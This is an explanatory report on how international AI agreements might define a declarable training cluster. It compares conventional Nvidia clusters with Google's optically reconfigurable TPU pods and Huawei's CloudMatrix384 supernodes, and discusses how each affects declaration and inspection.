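# Defining a declarable AI training cluster when the interconnect is proprietary

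## Why agreements count clusters, and what a cluster is made of

An AI training cluster is a group of accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of AI, that work together over fast data links to train an AI model. The relevant accelerators here are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend NPUs. Several proposals for international agreements would have states declare their clusters and let inspectors check them, which requires both sides to agree on where a cluster ends. Conventional clusters have a more or less clear boundary. It is much harder to tell where one Google or Huawei cluster ends and the next begins, because both companies design the links between their accelerators as well as the accelerators themselves, and can use software to change which accelerators work together.

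### What a declaration does

A declaration is a party's formal statement of what it holds under an agreement, which others may check. Since the 1980s, arms control treaties have required the two sides to exchange data and admit inspectors to confirm it, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. New START, the treaty on American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, worked this way. Every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier, the parties told each other where each one was and how many warheads it had, and each side could make 18 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011).

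Eighteen visits cannot cover an arsenal, but a random sample can still expose cheating. The Center quotes a calculation by Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists, which supposes that Russia loaded too many warheads on a tenth of its missiles and lied about it. One random inspection would have a 10% chance of exposing the lie, so ten inspections would miss it with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. If Russia cheated on a fifth of its missiles, the chance of missing it would fall to about 11%. The calculation assumes that the declared object is still the same object on the day of the visit, which nobody had to spell out for missiles. If an owner could merge two missiles overnight and split them again by morning, an inspector who found a mismatch could not tell whether the owner had lied or only rearranged the missiles.

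A factory's boundaries are harder to define than a missile's, so the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines three nested levels. A "unit" is the equipment needed to make, process or consume a chemical; a "plant" is a relatively self-contained area or building with one or more units; a "plant site" is one or more plants in one place under one operational control. The boundary that a state declares for a facility is called the "declared perimeter". The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016), written for British firms that receive inspections, describes their aim as verifying that the plant site's declaration is accurate and that the activities there match it.

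The second task is to look for what nobody declared. In *Verification and other safeguards activities*, the IAEA asks whether a state has accounted for all its nuclear material and whether it is doing undeclared nuclear work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division to AI. Its verifier first checks that the declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules, then that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A vague unit would weaken both checks, because inspectors would not know what to compare with the declared entry, and an owner caught with an unlisted group of accelerators could answer that it was never a cluster.

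### Why groups of chips

AI needs data, algorithms and computing hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that hardware is the easiest of the three to control verifiably because it is the only physical asset. A few companies also dominate its supply. The *Summary* of the agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC fabricates them, and only ASML makes the machines needed to fabricate them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) considers limits on training practical to verify because the most advanced training requires thousands of expensive, specialised parts. Baker and colleagues limit their scope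 to thousands of high-end chips running for several months, partly so that verification need not cover small machines and consumer hardware.

The proposals do track individual chips to some extent. An earlier MIRI *Summary* (2026), on verification mechanisms, recommends tracking chips in preference to data centres, because many data centres train no AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines a registry of uniquely numbered chips with audits of data centres. But a registry gives only numbers and owners, while a limit on large training runs depends on which chips can train a model together. Numbers and owners alone do not distinguish a thousand accelerators in a thousand offices from a thousand in one hall with fast links between them.

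Researchers disagree about how large this difference is. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would mean that small sites need checking too. Baker and colleagues go further and define thousands of chips under one entity as a single cluster even when they sit in many locations, a usage they admit is unconventional. For most training so far, though, the links have mattered a great deal because of how engineers divide the work.

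### Three ways to split a training run

A language model is a stack of layers, each made up mainly of large tables of numbers called weights. Training repeats one step: run a batch of text through the layers, measure the error, work backwards to find how each weight should change, and change it. The largest models are too big to fit on one accelerator and would take centuries to train on one, so developers split the work across many in three ways, usually all at once.

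Data parallelism makes several copies of the model and gives each a different share of the batch. The copies run independently for most of the step. Near its end, they combine the weight changes they have computed, so that they all start the next step with the same weights. The exchange is large, but it happens once per step and can overlap with the arithmetic.

Tensor parallelism splits the work inside a single layer. Each accelerator holds part of the layer's weights and computes part of the result, and the group must add up these partial results before the computation can continue. In the usual scheme for language models, this happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. A model with 100 layers therefore needs 400 exchanges for each portion of the batch. The accelerators are mostly idle during these exchanges, so this method needs the fastest links.

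Pipeline parallelism assigns each group of accelerators a run of consecutive layers. Each group passes its output to the next group, then starts on the next portion of the batch. With 16 groups, each portion is handed over only 15 times in each direction, and each handover is fairly small, so slower links are enough. However, some groups sit idle at the start and end of each training step, while the pipeline fills or empties.

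Meta combined the three when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on as many as 16,384 Nvidia H100s. For much of the run, it used tensor groups of 8 accelerators, linked 16 groups into a pipeline, and ran 128 copies of that pipeline (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). Each tensor group had 8 accelerators because one server holds 8 H100s.

### From die to fleet

The cluster that trained that model is a good conventional example, and it has every level at which someone might set the boundary of a declarable cluster.

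| Level | In Meta's cluster | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Die | One piece of silicon that does the arithmetic | 1 |
| Package | The die with its memory, the part that Nvidia sells | 1 |
| Host | A server whose ordinary processors feed and manage the accelerators | 8 |
| Scale-up domain | The accelerators with the fastest links between them, here the same eight | 8 |
| Rack | A cabinet with two hosts | 16 |
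| Scale-out network | The slower network that joins 1,536 racks | 24,576 |
| Building | The hall that houses that network | at least 24,576 |
| Campus | All the buildings on one site | depends on the site |
| Fleet | Everything the company runs | 350,000 planned for the end of 2024 |

Even the bottom rows are ambiguous. An H100 package holds one arithmetic die, but packages of Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, hold two, so a treaty that counts "chips" has to specify whether it means dies or packages. The order of the rows can also change. In the GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell system, the fastest links join 72 packages across a whole rack, so the scale-up domain is larger than the host.

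In Meta's cluster, the important boundary was around each server. Inside a server, each H100 could send 450 gigabytes a second to its neighbours over NVLink, Nvidia's own link technology, but it could send only 50 through its network port. Nvidia supplied the eight accelerators and the switches between them on one board, and no software setting could add a ninth accelerator. Outside the server, Meta used Ethernet, with some of the switches made by Arista, an independent company. An inspector could have counted the servers, read the model numbers on the switches and traced the cables to their ends.

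The cluster's outer boundary was a little less clear. The network consisted of eight blocks of 3,072 accelerators, with much less capacity between blocks than within them, and the training run used only part of it. One could argue for declaring a block, the whole network, or only the part in use. But the layout was fixed, and an outsider could look up its parts.

### What makes an interconnect proprietary

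The interconnect is the whole set of links, switches and protocols through which accelerators exchange data. It is proprietary when the firm that makes or operates the cluster has designed the interconnect's hardware, protocol and control software. NVLink fits this definition, but it caused few problems for counting clusters while it linked only the eight accelerators inside a box that Nvidia sold to hundreds of customers. Counting becomes harder when a proprietary interconnect reaches across racks and its owner decides how far it extends. Google's pods, in which optical switches can regroup thousands of TPUs, and Huawei's supernodes, in which hundreds of Ascend packages work almost as one machine, both use interconnects of this kind.

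When an interconnect is proprietary, inspectors can lose three sources of information: a public specification, an independent supplier and sales records. A public specification gives the top speed of a link and the number of ports on a switch, and lets inspectors build instruments that read the traffic. Without one, they depend on the owner's figures. An independent supplier can explain what its equipment can connect, and can sell inspectors an identical switch to take apart. Sales records let inspectors compare the number of switches shipped with the number declared. A firm that builds switches for its own use issues no invoices for them, although its contract manufacturers and the makers of optical parts will have some records. Inspectors don't always lose all three sources, because a company may publish its protocol and still be the only one to make the switches.

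Systems like these may make up a growing share of what a treaty would have to cover, at least in China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese firms may buy under licence. Bessent attributed this to the Chinese effort to build a domestic chip industry.

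### Where negotiations stand

As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force requires a state to declare its AI clusters. At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and on an AI dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). According to Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. None of the commitments announced so far covers hardware.

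Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for it: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and is kept from bad actors. A duty to declare clusters could most naturally build on the guardrails for disclosure and independent checks, but the announcement proposes no such duty.

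The detailed draft agreements come from researchers. The most specific is MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would bring every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but that five years of serious effort could change that.

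Declarations might come well before any limits. MIRI's summary of its agreement sketches a path on which the two powers first track AI hardware at home, then periodically tell each other about the hardware behind their most consequential systems, and only then negotiate caps on training. They would have to settle the unit of declaration at the second stage. Suppose a company has 9,000 accelerators in one building and runs them as a single group this week and as 36 groups of 250 the next. Its government could defensibly declare either one cluster or 36. Before anyone can check the declaration, the parties have to agree on which set of chips should be declared as one cluster.

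## How Google joins and regroups TPUs with optical switches

Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU, comes in installations of 9,216 chips. Google can split an installation into smaller groups and later rejoin them without moving a cable. This method dates from TPU v4, which went into production in 2020, and Google has kept it in its later systems for large training runs. TPU v4 is the best guide to the current systems because Google's engineers have described it in unusual detail.

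### From fixed pods to movable cubes

Google's first two training chips, TPU v2 (2017) and TPU v3 (2018), came in "pods" with a permanent layout, which *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) calls static pods. A TPU v2 pod was a 16×16 grid of 256 chips, and a TPU v3 pod was a 32×32 grid of 1,024. Each chip had direct links to its four neighbours, and the last chip in every row and column was linked back to the first, which made the grid a torus. The wraparound links roughly halve the longest path a message has to take, which matters because every chip in a pod contains its own router and the chips pass messages along for one another.

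In a static pod, a job that needed 256 chips had to wait until 256 adjacent chips were free and working. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian et al., 2023) reports that nobody could use a TPU v3 pod until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable, so one late delivery delayed the whole machine. This fixed wiring was inconvenient for Google, but it would have made clusters easier to declare under a treaty, because a TPU v3 pod remained a single cluster of 1,024 chips unless somebody laid new cables. Google did join four pods into a "multipod" of 4,096 chips, with limited routing between chips, to explore how to train larger models.

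Google wanted TPU v4 machines to routinely have 4,096 chips, this time in a three-dimensional torus, where each chip has six neighbours. Wiring the whole machine with fixed cables would have made the old problems worse, so the engineers looked for a building block. A cube gives the most capacity between the two halves of such a machine, and they considered two sizes, 4×4×4 (64 chips) and 8×8×8 (512 chips). Google chose the smaller cube because 64 chips and their 16 host servers fit in one rack, while 512 chips and their hosts need several. Copper cables join the chips inside each cube, and software cannot rearrange these connections.

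### How the mirrors make a torus

A cube has six faces with 16 chips on each, and every chip on a face has a link pointing out of that face, which makes 96 links per cube. All 96 are optical fibres that run to optical circuit switches. Inside each switch, tiny movable mirrors direct light from one fibre into another. Light that enters at one port can leave only at one other port until software moves the mirrors. The switch does not read the data or decide where each packet should go. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues compare the switch to a plugboard.

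A TPU v4 pod has 48 of these switches because of its torus layout. To close a ring, it must be possible to connect a link on one face of a cube to the matching link on the opposite face, so both must run to the same switch. Each cube's 96 links therefore form 48 pairs, with one switch for each pair. A switch has 128 working ports, enough for one pair from each of 64 cubes, plus eight spares for tests and repairs. That gives the pod 64 × 64 = 4,096 chips and 64 × 96 = 6,144 optical links.

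To see how regrouping works, suppose that cubes A and B are running separate jobs. In every switch, the mirrors connect A's link on one face to A's link on the opposite face, and do the same for B, so each cube is a closed torus of 64 chips. To merge them into a 4×4×8 torus of 128 chips, the 16 switches that serve the long dimension turn their mirrors so that the top of A connects to the bottom of B and the top of B connects to the bottom of A. This changes two light paths in each switch, or 32 in total. The other 32 switches stay as they were. Reversing the changes produces two separate machines again.

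Because every cube has a fibre pair in every switch, any cube can take any position in a larger torus. A user who needs eight cubes can have any eight of the 64, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) lists the constraints that remain: the wiring inside each cube is fixed, each face has a fixed number of optical ports, and a light path can only join two ports on the same switch. The last constraint determines the boundary of the pod, which Google also calls a superpod, because a cube whose fibres run to other switches cannot join the torus, even if it is in the next rack.

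A slice is the group of cubes that Google joins for one job. Software can also change a slice's shape while keeping its size. A 512-chip slice can be a compact 8×8×8 block or a longer 4×4×32 block, and the longer shape suits pipeline parallelism. In a "twisted" torus, the links that close a ring connect at an offset. On a 4×4×8 slice, the twist raised throughput by a factor of 1.63 when every chip sent data to every other chip.

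The switches, fibres and other optical parts account for less than 5% of the pod's capital cost and less than 3% of its power. They allow the pod to keep working when parts of it break. Zu and colleagues calculate that a 1,024-host pod with fixed cables would need each host to be available 99.9% of the time to support a job that uses them all, whereas 99% is enough with the switches. Google can also use each cube as soon as it arrives, so a pod may be in use for some time before it reaches its full size. These benefits would make Google reluctant to return to fixed cables to simplify its declaration.

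### One job from request to launch

Software decides which cubes form a slice. In the account by Zu and colleagues, a user who wants 512 chips sets off the following steps:

1. The user asks for a shape, in this case 8×8×8, and generally selects a "cell", a large set of machines under one scheduler. A cell may include several TPU v4 pods.
2. Borg, the scheduler that assigns machines to jobs in Google's data centres, puts the request in a queue. When the job's turn comes, Borg picks eight free cubes and publishes a request to connect them.
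3. The Pod Manager, the program that controls a pod's optical switches, finds the request. It gives each cube a position in the shape, works out which faces have to meet, and compares the result with the connections already in place. It then has the switches turn the mirrors for those that differ. This slice needs eight light paths in each of the 48 switches, so at most 384 paths change. If a port is faulty, the Pod Manager rejects the set and Borg proposes another.
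4. Borg sends the user's program to the 128 hosts of the eight cubes, which first run a health check.
5. libtpunet, a software library that runs as part of the job, explores the links from chip to chip and confirms that they form the shape the user requested. It numbers the chips and writes the routing tables that tell each one where to forward a message.
6. The compiler divides the model among the 512 chips, and training starts.

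A job smaller than one cube skips the third step, because it needs no mirrors.

The mirrors switch in milliseconds. *Gemini* (2023), the Gemini Team's report on Google's first models of that name, gives a longer figure of "around 10 seconds" for regrouping cubes into a new torus. Even that is short enough for Google to rearrange a pod while an inspector walks across the hall. The extra time is probably needed because the two ends of each link have to re-establish contact and the signal has to settle before libtpunet can start.

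Google keeps a slice in one shape for the whole job, although the switches would allow changes midway. The chips in the slice can change, however. When a part fails, the job saves its progress if it can, and Borg restarts it on healthy cubes. Borg can also pack several small jobs into fewer cubes, or move a job to another pod to make room for a very large one. An inspector who recorded the serial numbers of the chips used in a training run's first week might therefore find different ones in its fifth, even though the run was the same size and nobody had hidden anything.

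Zu and colleagues report many tens of thousands of switch changes per pod per day, or roughly one every couple of seconds. The slices themselves probably change less often. If each light path counts as one change, about a hundred jobs like the one above could produce 40,000 changes. Even so, a list of a pod's slices could be out of date within hours. A list of cubes would be more stable. Each cube has an identifier that is unique across Google, much as every missile had one under New START. Inspectors might also want to see the Pod Manager's record of the current connections between cubes.

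### Slice sizes on one day in 2022

Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues sampled the TPU v4 slices in use on one day in November 2022. The middle column of the table gives their percentages, which omit slice sizes with a share below 0.1%. The right-hand column roughly converts the percentages into chips, assuming that they count slices and that slices of all sizes ran for the same length of time.

| Chips in the slice | Share of slices | Approximate share of chips |
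|---|---|---|
| Under 64 | 29% | 1% |
| 64 | 14% | 2% |
| 128 to 192 | 18% | 6% |
| 256 to 384 | 12% | 8% |
| 512 to 768 | 13% | 17% |
| 1,024 to 1,536 | 4% | 11% |
| 2,048 to 3,072 | 8% | 56% |

Most slices were small, but the largest 8% would have held more than half of the chips. A rule that required declarations only for slices of 2,048 chips or more would have exempted more than nine in ten slices and still covered most of the computing. These figures are from one day at one company four years ago, and jobs have probably grown since then.

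The sample contains no slice of 4,096 chips, the size of a full pod. The most common large slice had 3,072 chips, or 48 of the 64 cubes. A slice that needed every cube could run only when nothing in the pod was broken, so Google keeps some cubes free as substitutes. The Gemini Team also held back a small number of cubes in each superpod as "hot standbys" when it trained Gemini Ultra. A standby cube does no work for the training run but can join it within seconds, so a declaration would have to specify whether it belongs to the cluster.

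Jouppi and colleagues say the switches also provide "air gapped network isolation" between slices, a security benefit for customers who share a pod. The TPU links between slices made of whole cubes are isolated in this way, because the switches' mirrors direct no light from one slice to another. But an air-gapped computer usually has no network connection at all, whereas TPU hosts are also on an ordinary data-centre network, over which slices can still exchange data at lower speed. Slices smaller than a cube may share the cube's copper wiring, and are separated by disabling links or giving each job exclusive use of its own links. Because the switches can be reconfigured, an owner could truthfully declare 64 isolated clusters of 64 chips and, about ten seconds later, run them as a single 4,096-chip machine.

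### Ironwood and its spare cubes

Google's later superpods have more cubes. A TPU v5p pod, from 2023, has 8,960 chips, and an Ironwood pod, from 2025, has 9,216 chips in 144 cubes. Google counts each package as one chip here, but an Ironwood package holds two compute dies, so the total would be 18,432 under a treaty that counted dies.

Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* why the total of 144 cubes is not a power of two, although TPU v4's total was. Slices of 2,048 chips are popular, and each takes 32 cubes. Four such slices need 128 cubes, which leaves 16 as substitutes.

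Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, use a simple model to estimate how many of the superpod's 144 cubes Google can rely on at once. They count a cube as available only if all 64 of its chips and every link between them work, and they assume that cubes fail independently and are equally likely to be available. Under this model, at least 130 cubes (8,320 chips) are available together for 95% of the month, and at least 125 cubes (8,000 chips) for 99%. Smaller jobs can use the rest of the superpod, and if one chip in a cube fails, customers can still use the other 63.

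A declaration could therefore list an Ironwood superpod as 9,216 chips installed or as 8,320 chips usable together. Only the first number can be checked by counting. The second is a forecast that depends on Google's failure rates and would change if Google got better at repairs. It is also not a maximum, because on some days more than 130 cubes (8,320 chips) will be working.

### TPU 8t and the million-chip cluster

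In April 2026, Google announced two eighth-generation systems, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for running finished models. TPU 8t keeps the three-dimensional torus and the 64-chip cube. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists its superpod at 9,600 chips, or 150 cubes, which is only 4% more chips than Ironwood's. The network that connects superpods changed more.

Google has long trained models on more than one superpod. *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support* (Jouppi and Swing, 2023) reports that up to eight TPU v4 superpods, or 32,768 chips, could stand in "a single cluster". Google trained PaLM, one of its earlier language models, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two pods over 56 days. Data travelled between the pods over the data-centre network, because no mirror connects a cube in one pod to a cube in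 another.

For TPU 8t, Google built a separate network for this traffic, called Virgo, with two layers of switches that have many ports each. It can link 134,000 chips, or about 14 superpods, though at a much lower speed per chip than the links inside a superpod. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*, describe three network layers that "operate as one unified compute domain": the fast links within a pod, Virgo between pods, and the older Jupiter network, which leads to storage and to other sites. They call the philosophy behind this design "campus-as-a-computer", although Virgo can also extend across several data centres.

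Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google can use its JAX and Pathways software to scale to more than a million TPUs in "a single training cluster". In the sentence before, they describe this as scaling training "beyond a single cluster", so they use "cluster" in two senses. A month later, Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks*, wrote of "up to a million" TPU 8t chips in "a single logical cluster". A million chips would fill more than 100 superpods.

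These numbers are the maximum the design allows. A comparison from 12 November 2026 in Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* still lists TPU 8t and TPU 8i as "coming soon". Google has not announced that it has a million of these chips in one place or in one job. A state that had to declare the largest cluster its companies could form would still have to decide whether the million-chip figure is credible.

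### TPU 8i and the systems of November 2026

TPU 8i uses the same kind of optical switch in a different layout, which Google calls Boardfly. Four chips on a tray form a building block with 16 external links. Eight building blocks form a group of 32 chips, and 11 of each block's links run over copper to the rest of its group. The other five are optical, which gives each group 40 optical ports. A pod has 36 groups, each with a direct optical connection to every other. *Shiftfly* (2026) calculates that these connections use 35 of each group's 40 ports. The pod has 1,152 chips in total, of which up to 1,024 are active at a time.

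This layout is meant to shorten the path between any two chips. In a torus of 8×8×16 chips, a message may need as many as 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. In a Boardfly pod it needs at most seven: up to three to reach the chip with the right optical link, one to cross to the other group, and up to three more to reach the destination chip. Short paths help most when every chip may need data from any other, as often happens when a trained model answers users.

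A cluster definition based on cubes or a torus would therefore not cover TPU 8i, while one based on optical switches would include it, at about an eighth of the size of a TPU 8t superpod. That size may grow, since each group has five spare optical ports and *Shiftfly* examines how to extend the interconnect beyond the pod.

In Google's newest systems, the type of chip is a poorer guide to the size of the cluster. On 9 November 2026, Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* announced two more eighth-generation TPUs, bringing the year's total to four. TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as TPU 8t but replaces the torus with Boardfly. It is mainly for running models on confidential data, and HelenTech's *Google、第 8 世代 TPU に「TPU 8tx」と「TPU 8i Max」を追加* (2026) reports that it can also handle small-scale training. An inspector who identified the silicon could not tell from that alone whether it belonged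 to a 9,600-chip superpod or a Boardfly system. TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips in one package, so counting packages would give half the number of chips.

Google says it takes years to design a new chip but months to assemble a new system around an existing one, so a treaty that listed approved or restricted systems by name would need frequent updates. Google also now lets customers install TPUs in their own data centres. Some future declarations may therefore have to come from companies that run an interconnect they did not design and that only Google fully understands.

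### What Google calls a unit, a cluster or a domain

Google's terms don't define where a cluster ends. Its pods range from 256 to 9,600 chips, so the number of pods in a job doesn't show how many chips it uses. Google trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma, one of its open models, on 4,096 TPU v5e chips in 16 pods, according to *Gemma* (2024). The same number of TPU v4 chips would have been a single pod. "Cluster" has meant anything from eight TPU v4 superpods to a million chips.

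The table lists the groups that Google's engineers have named, from smallest to largest, followed by those with no stated size. The third column shows what holds each group together, which determines how hard the group would be to change. Technicians have to move copper cables by hand, whereas software can turn the mirrors in an optical switch in milliseconds.

| Google's term | Chips | What joins them | Source |
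|---|---|---|---|
| "Building block" (TPU 8i) | 4 | Links on one tray | Gupta and Mugazambi |
| "Group" (TPU 8i) | 32 | Copper cables | Gupta and Mugazambi |
| Cube, a "hardware unit" | 64 | Copper cables in one rack | Zu and colleagues |
| Slice | 1 to 3,072 in the 2022 sample | Copper, and mirrors if it fills one cube or more | Jouppi and colleagues, 2023 |
| Pod (TPU v2) | 256 | Fixed cables | Zu and colleagues |
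| Pod (TPU v5e) | 256 | Links in a 16×16 torus | *Gemma* |
| Pod (TPU v3) | 1,024 | Fixed cables | Zu and colleagues |
| Pod (TPU 8i) | 1,152, with up to 1,024 active | Copper and mirrors | Gupta and Mugazambi |
| "Multipod" (TPU v3) | 4,096 | Links between four static pods | Zu and colleagues |
| Pod or superpod (TPU v4), "one ICI domain" (ICI is Google's name for the TPU links) | 4,096 | Copper and mirrors | Zu and colleagues |
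| Pod or "supercomputer" (TPU v5p) | 8,960 | Copper and mirrors | Jouppi and colleagues, 2026 |
| Superpod (Ironwood), "a single domain" | 9,216 | Copper and mirrors | Vasudev and Pichika |
| Superpod (TPU 8t) | 9,600 | Copper and mirrors | Gupta and Mugazambi |
| "A single cluster" (TPU v4) | Up to 32,768, in eight superpods | Data-centre network | Jouppi and Swing |
| "A single fabric" (TPU 8t) | 134,000 | Virgo | Siman-Tov and Singh |
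| "A single logical cluster" (TPU 8t) | Up to a million | Virgo, with JAX and Pathways | Koley and Singh |
| "A single training cluster" | More than a million | JAX and Pathways, over several networks | Gupta and Mugazambi |
| "Multi-slice cluster" (Ironwood) | No size given | Connections between slices | Vasudev and Pichika |
| Borg cell | No size given; may include several TPU v4 pods | A shared scheduler | Zu and colleagues |
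| "One unified compute domain" | No size given | Pod links, Virgo and Jupiter | Siman-Tov and Singh |

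## How Huawei makes hundreds of chips act as one machine

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and computing company, regroups its accelerators in software and leaves the cables and switches as they are, whereas Google regroups its TPUs by turning mirrors. The best-documented example is CloudMatrix384, a supernode in which 384 Ascend packages exchange data almost as fast between servers as within one. In his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu (2025), explains that the company has no access to the most advanced chip manufacturing and is trying to make up for it by connecting more chips. Huawei would therefore probably resist any treaty rule that favoured small supernodes.

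### From package to supernode

Huawei sells the hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. Its cloud division built the CloudMatrix384 service on the same hardware, so a careless declaration could list one machine twice. The machine's 384 accelerators are Ascend 910Cs, each a package with two dies, so a treaty that counted dies would count 768.

According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the machine has 48 nodes. Each node is a server with eight Ascend accelerator packages, four of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs and seven switch chips for Unified Bus, the interconnect that Huawei designed for its supernodes. In total, the machine has 384 accelerators and 192 CPUs. Twelve compute racks hold the nodes, and four communication racks hold a second tier of switches.

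The second tier consists of seven separate networks, or sub-planes, and each of a node's seven switch chips connects to a different one. A sub-plane has 16 switch chips with 48 ports each. A node's switch chip has one link to each of the 16 chips in its sub-plane, so every second-tier chip has one port for each of the 48 nodes. A message to another node goes up through a switch on the sender's board, across one second-tier switch, and down through a switch on the receiver's board.

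These ports limit the machine to 48 nodes, which use all of them. Zuo and colleagues calculate that a version with 36 nodes (288 packages) would also fill every port, with only three-quarters as many second-tier switches. A version with 44 nodes would need the full set of switches and leave 8% of their capacity idle. Huawei therefore has a financial reason to build supernodes in a few standard sizes.

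### Why the server boundary almost disappears

A network is non-blocking if every machine can send at full speed at once, as long as no two send to the same receiver. Many data-centre networks can't do this, because designers save money by giving the upper switches less capacity than the machines below them could use. In CloudMatrix384, a node's links to the second tier can together carry as much data as the Unified Bus connections inside the node.

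As a result, Zuo and colleagues report, an accelerator loses less than 3% of its bandwidth (the data it can send per second) when it communicates with another node instead of within its own. In Meta's Llama cluster, bandwidth fell by 89% when an accelerator communicated outside its server. Each message between CloudMatrix384's nodes also takes up to a microsecond longer, but this adds little to the time most exchanges take. In one test, a group of just 8 dies took 118 microseconds to combine its results, so another microsecond would have added less than 1%.

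Software does not yet use all of this capacity. The test measured one step in running a "mixture-of-experts" model, which contains many sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Each die reached 131 gigabytes a second in a group of 8 dies, but only 103 in a group of 256, which needs at least 16 nodes. For a related operation, the figure fell from 71 to 54, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to their current software. These losses of a fifth to a quarter are much larger than 3%, but still small enough for a job to spread over many servers.

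Tensor-parallel groups can extend across servers on CloudMatrix384, whereas in Meta's cluster they stayed within one server. To answer users' requests with the DeepSeek-R1 model, Huawei's engineers spread its experts over 320 dies, or 160 packages, which fill 20 servers. If a treaty defined each server as a cluster, a CloudMatrix384 would count as 48 clusters even while it worked as one machine.

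### Three networks in one machine

CloudMatrix384 has three networks, which Huawei calls planes. The Unified Bus plane joins all the accelerators and ordinary processors in the supernode. The other two connect the supernode to systems outside it.

The RDMA plane connects supernodes to one another. RDMA, or remote direct memory access, lets one machine read and write another's memory without going through the other machine's processor. Huawei uses a standard version that runs over Ethernet, and only the accelerators connect to this plane. A training run too big for one supernode would exchange data over these links, so a rule based on link speed would have to specify whether they are fast enough for several supernodes to count as one cluster. Traffic on the RDMA plane doesn't prove that a job uses several supernodes, because Huawei also uses the plane to move data between accelerators in the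 same supernode when it wants to keep the Unified Bus clear for more urgent traffic.

The VPC (virtual private cloud) plane connects the supernode to the rest of the data centre through each node's Qingtian network card. It carries management commands, stored files and users' requests.

Huawei eventually wants to merge the RDMA and VPC planes. Zuo and colleagues argue that the ordinary data-centre network could handle most traffic between supernodes, because tensor parallelism and other demanding methods stay inside a supernode. A merged network could join accelerators of different generations into very large clusters and connect them across regions. It would also make a cluster's outer boundary harder to find. Inspectors could now trace cables that serve only accelerators, but after a merger the same cables would also carry training data, stored files and management traffic.

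### Shared memory and logical supernodes

Zuo and colleagues describe the principle behind CloudMatrix as "everything can be pooled, treated equally, and combined freely". Memory is the clearest example. In a conventional server, an accelerator that needs more memory than its package holds uses its own host's memory. In CloudMatrix384, software combines the host memory of many nodes into one pool, and an accelerator can fetch data from any part of it over the Unified Bus.

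Suppose eight groups of accelerators need to load the same 671-billion-parameter model from storage. If each group fetches its own copy, they compete for one connection and each waits about 2,560 seconds. With the pool, they wait about 320 seconds and share one copy in host memory. Zuo and colleagues call these times illustrative, but the saving shows why customers would want the pool. The pool makes a cluster harder to declare because one group may depend on memory in servers whose accelerators are working for another group.

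Huawei pools the ordinary processors too, so an accelerator can work with processors in other nodes. Zuo and colleagues propose going further and building some nodes mainly from accelerators and others mainly from processors. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, already moves in this direction. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (Tao, 2026) describes cabinets that hold 64 accelerators and 16 processors on separate blades. A treaty that defined a host as one server with its own accelerators would be hard to apply to these cabinets.

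Huawei Cloud's software can turn any suitable set of nodes into what it calls a "logical supernode instance". The work is divided among four programs:

1. MatrixResource chooses the physical nodes, taking account of how the network connects them.
2. MatrixLink configures the Unified Bus and RDMA links and decides how traffic should flow.
3. MatrixCompute joins the nodes into one instance. It can later change the size of the instance or replace a node that fails.
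4. MatrixContainer starts the user's program on the instance.

The first two programs have agents on the Qingtian card in every node. Their records would be the natural place to look for the current grouping, as the Pod Manager's records would be at Google.

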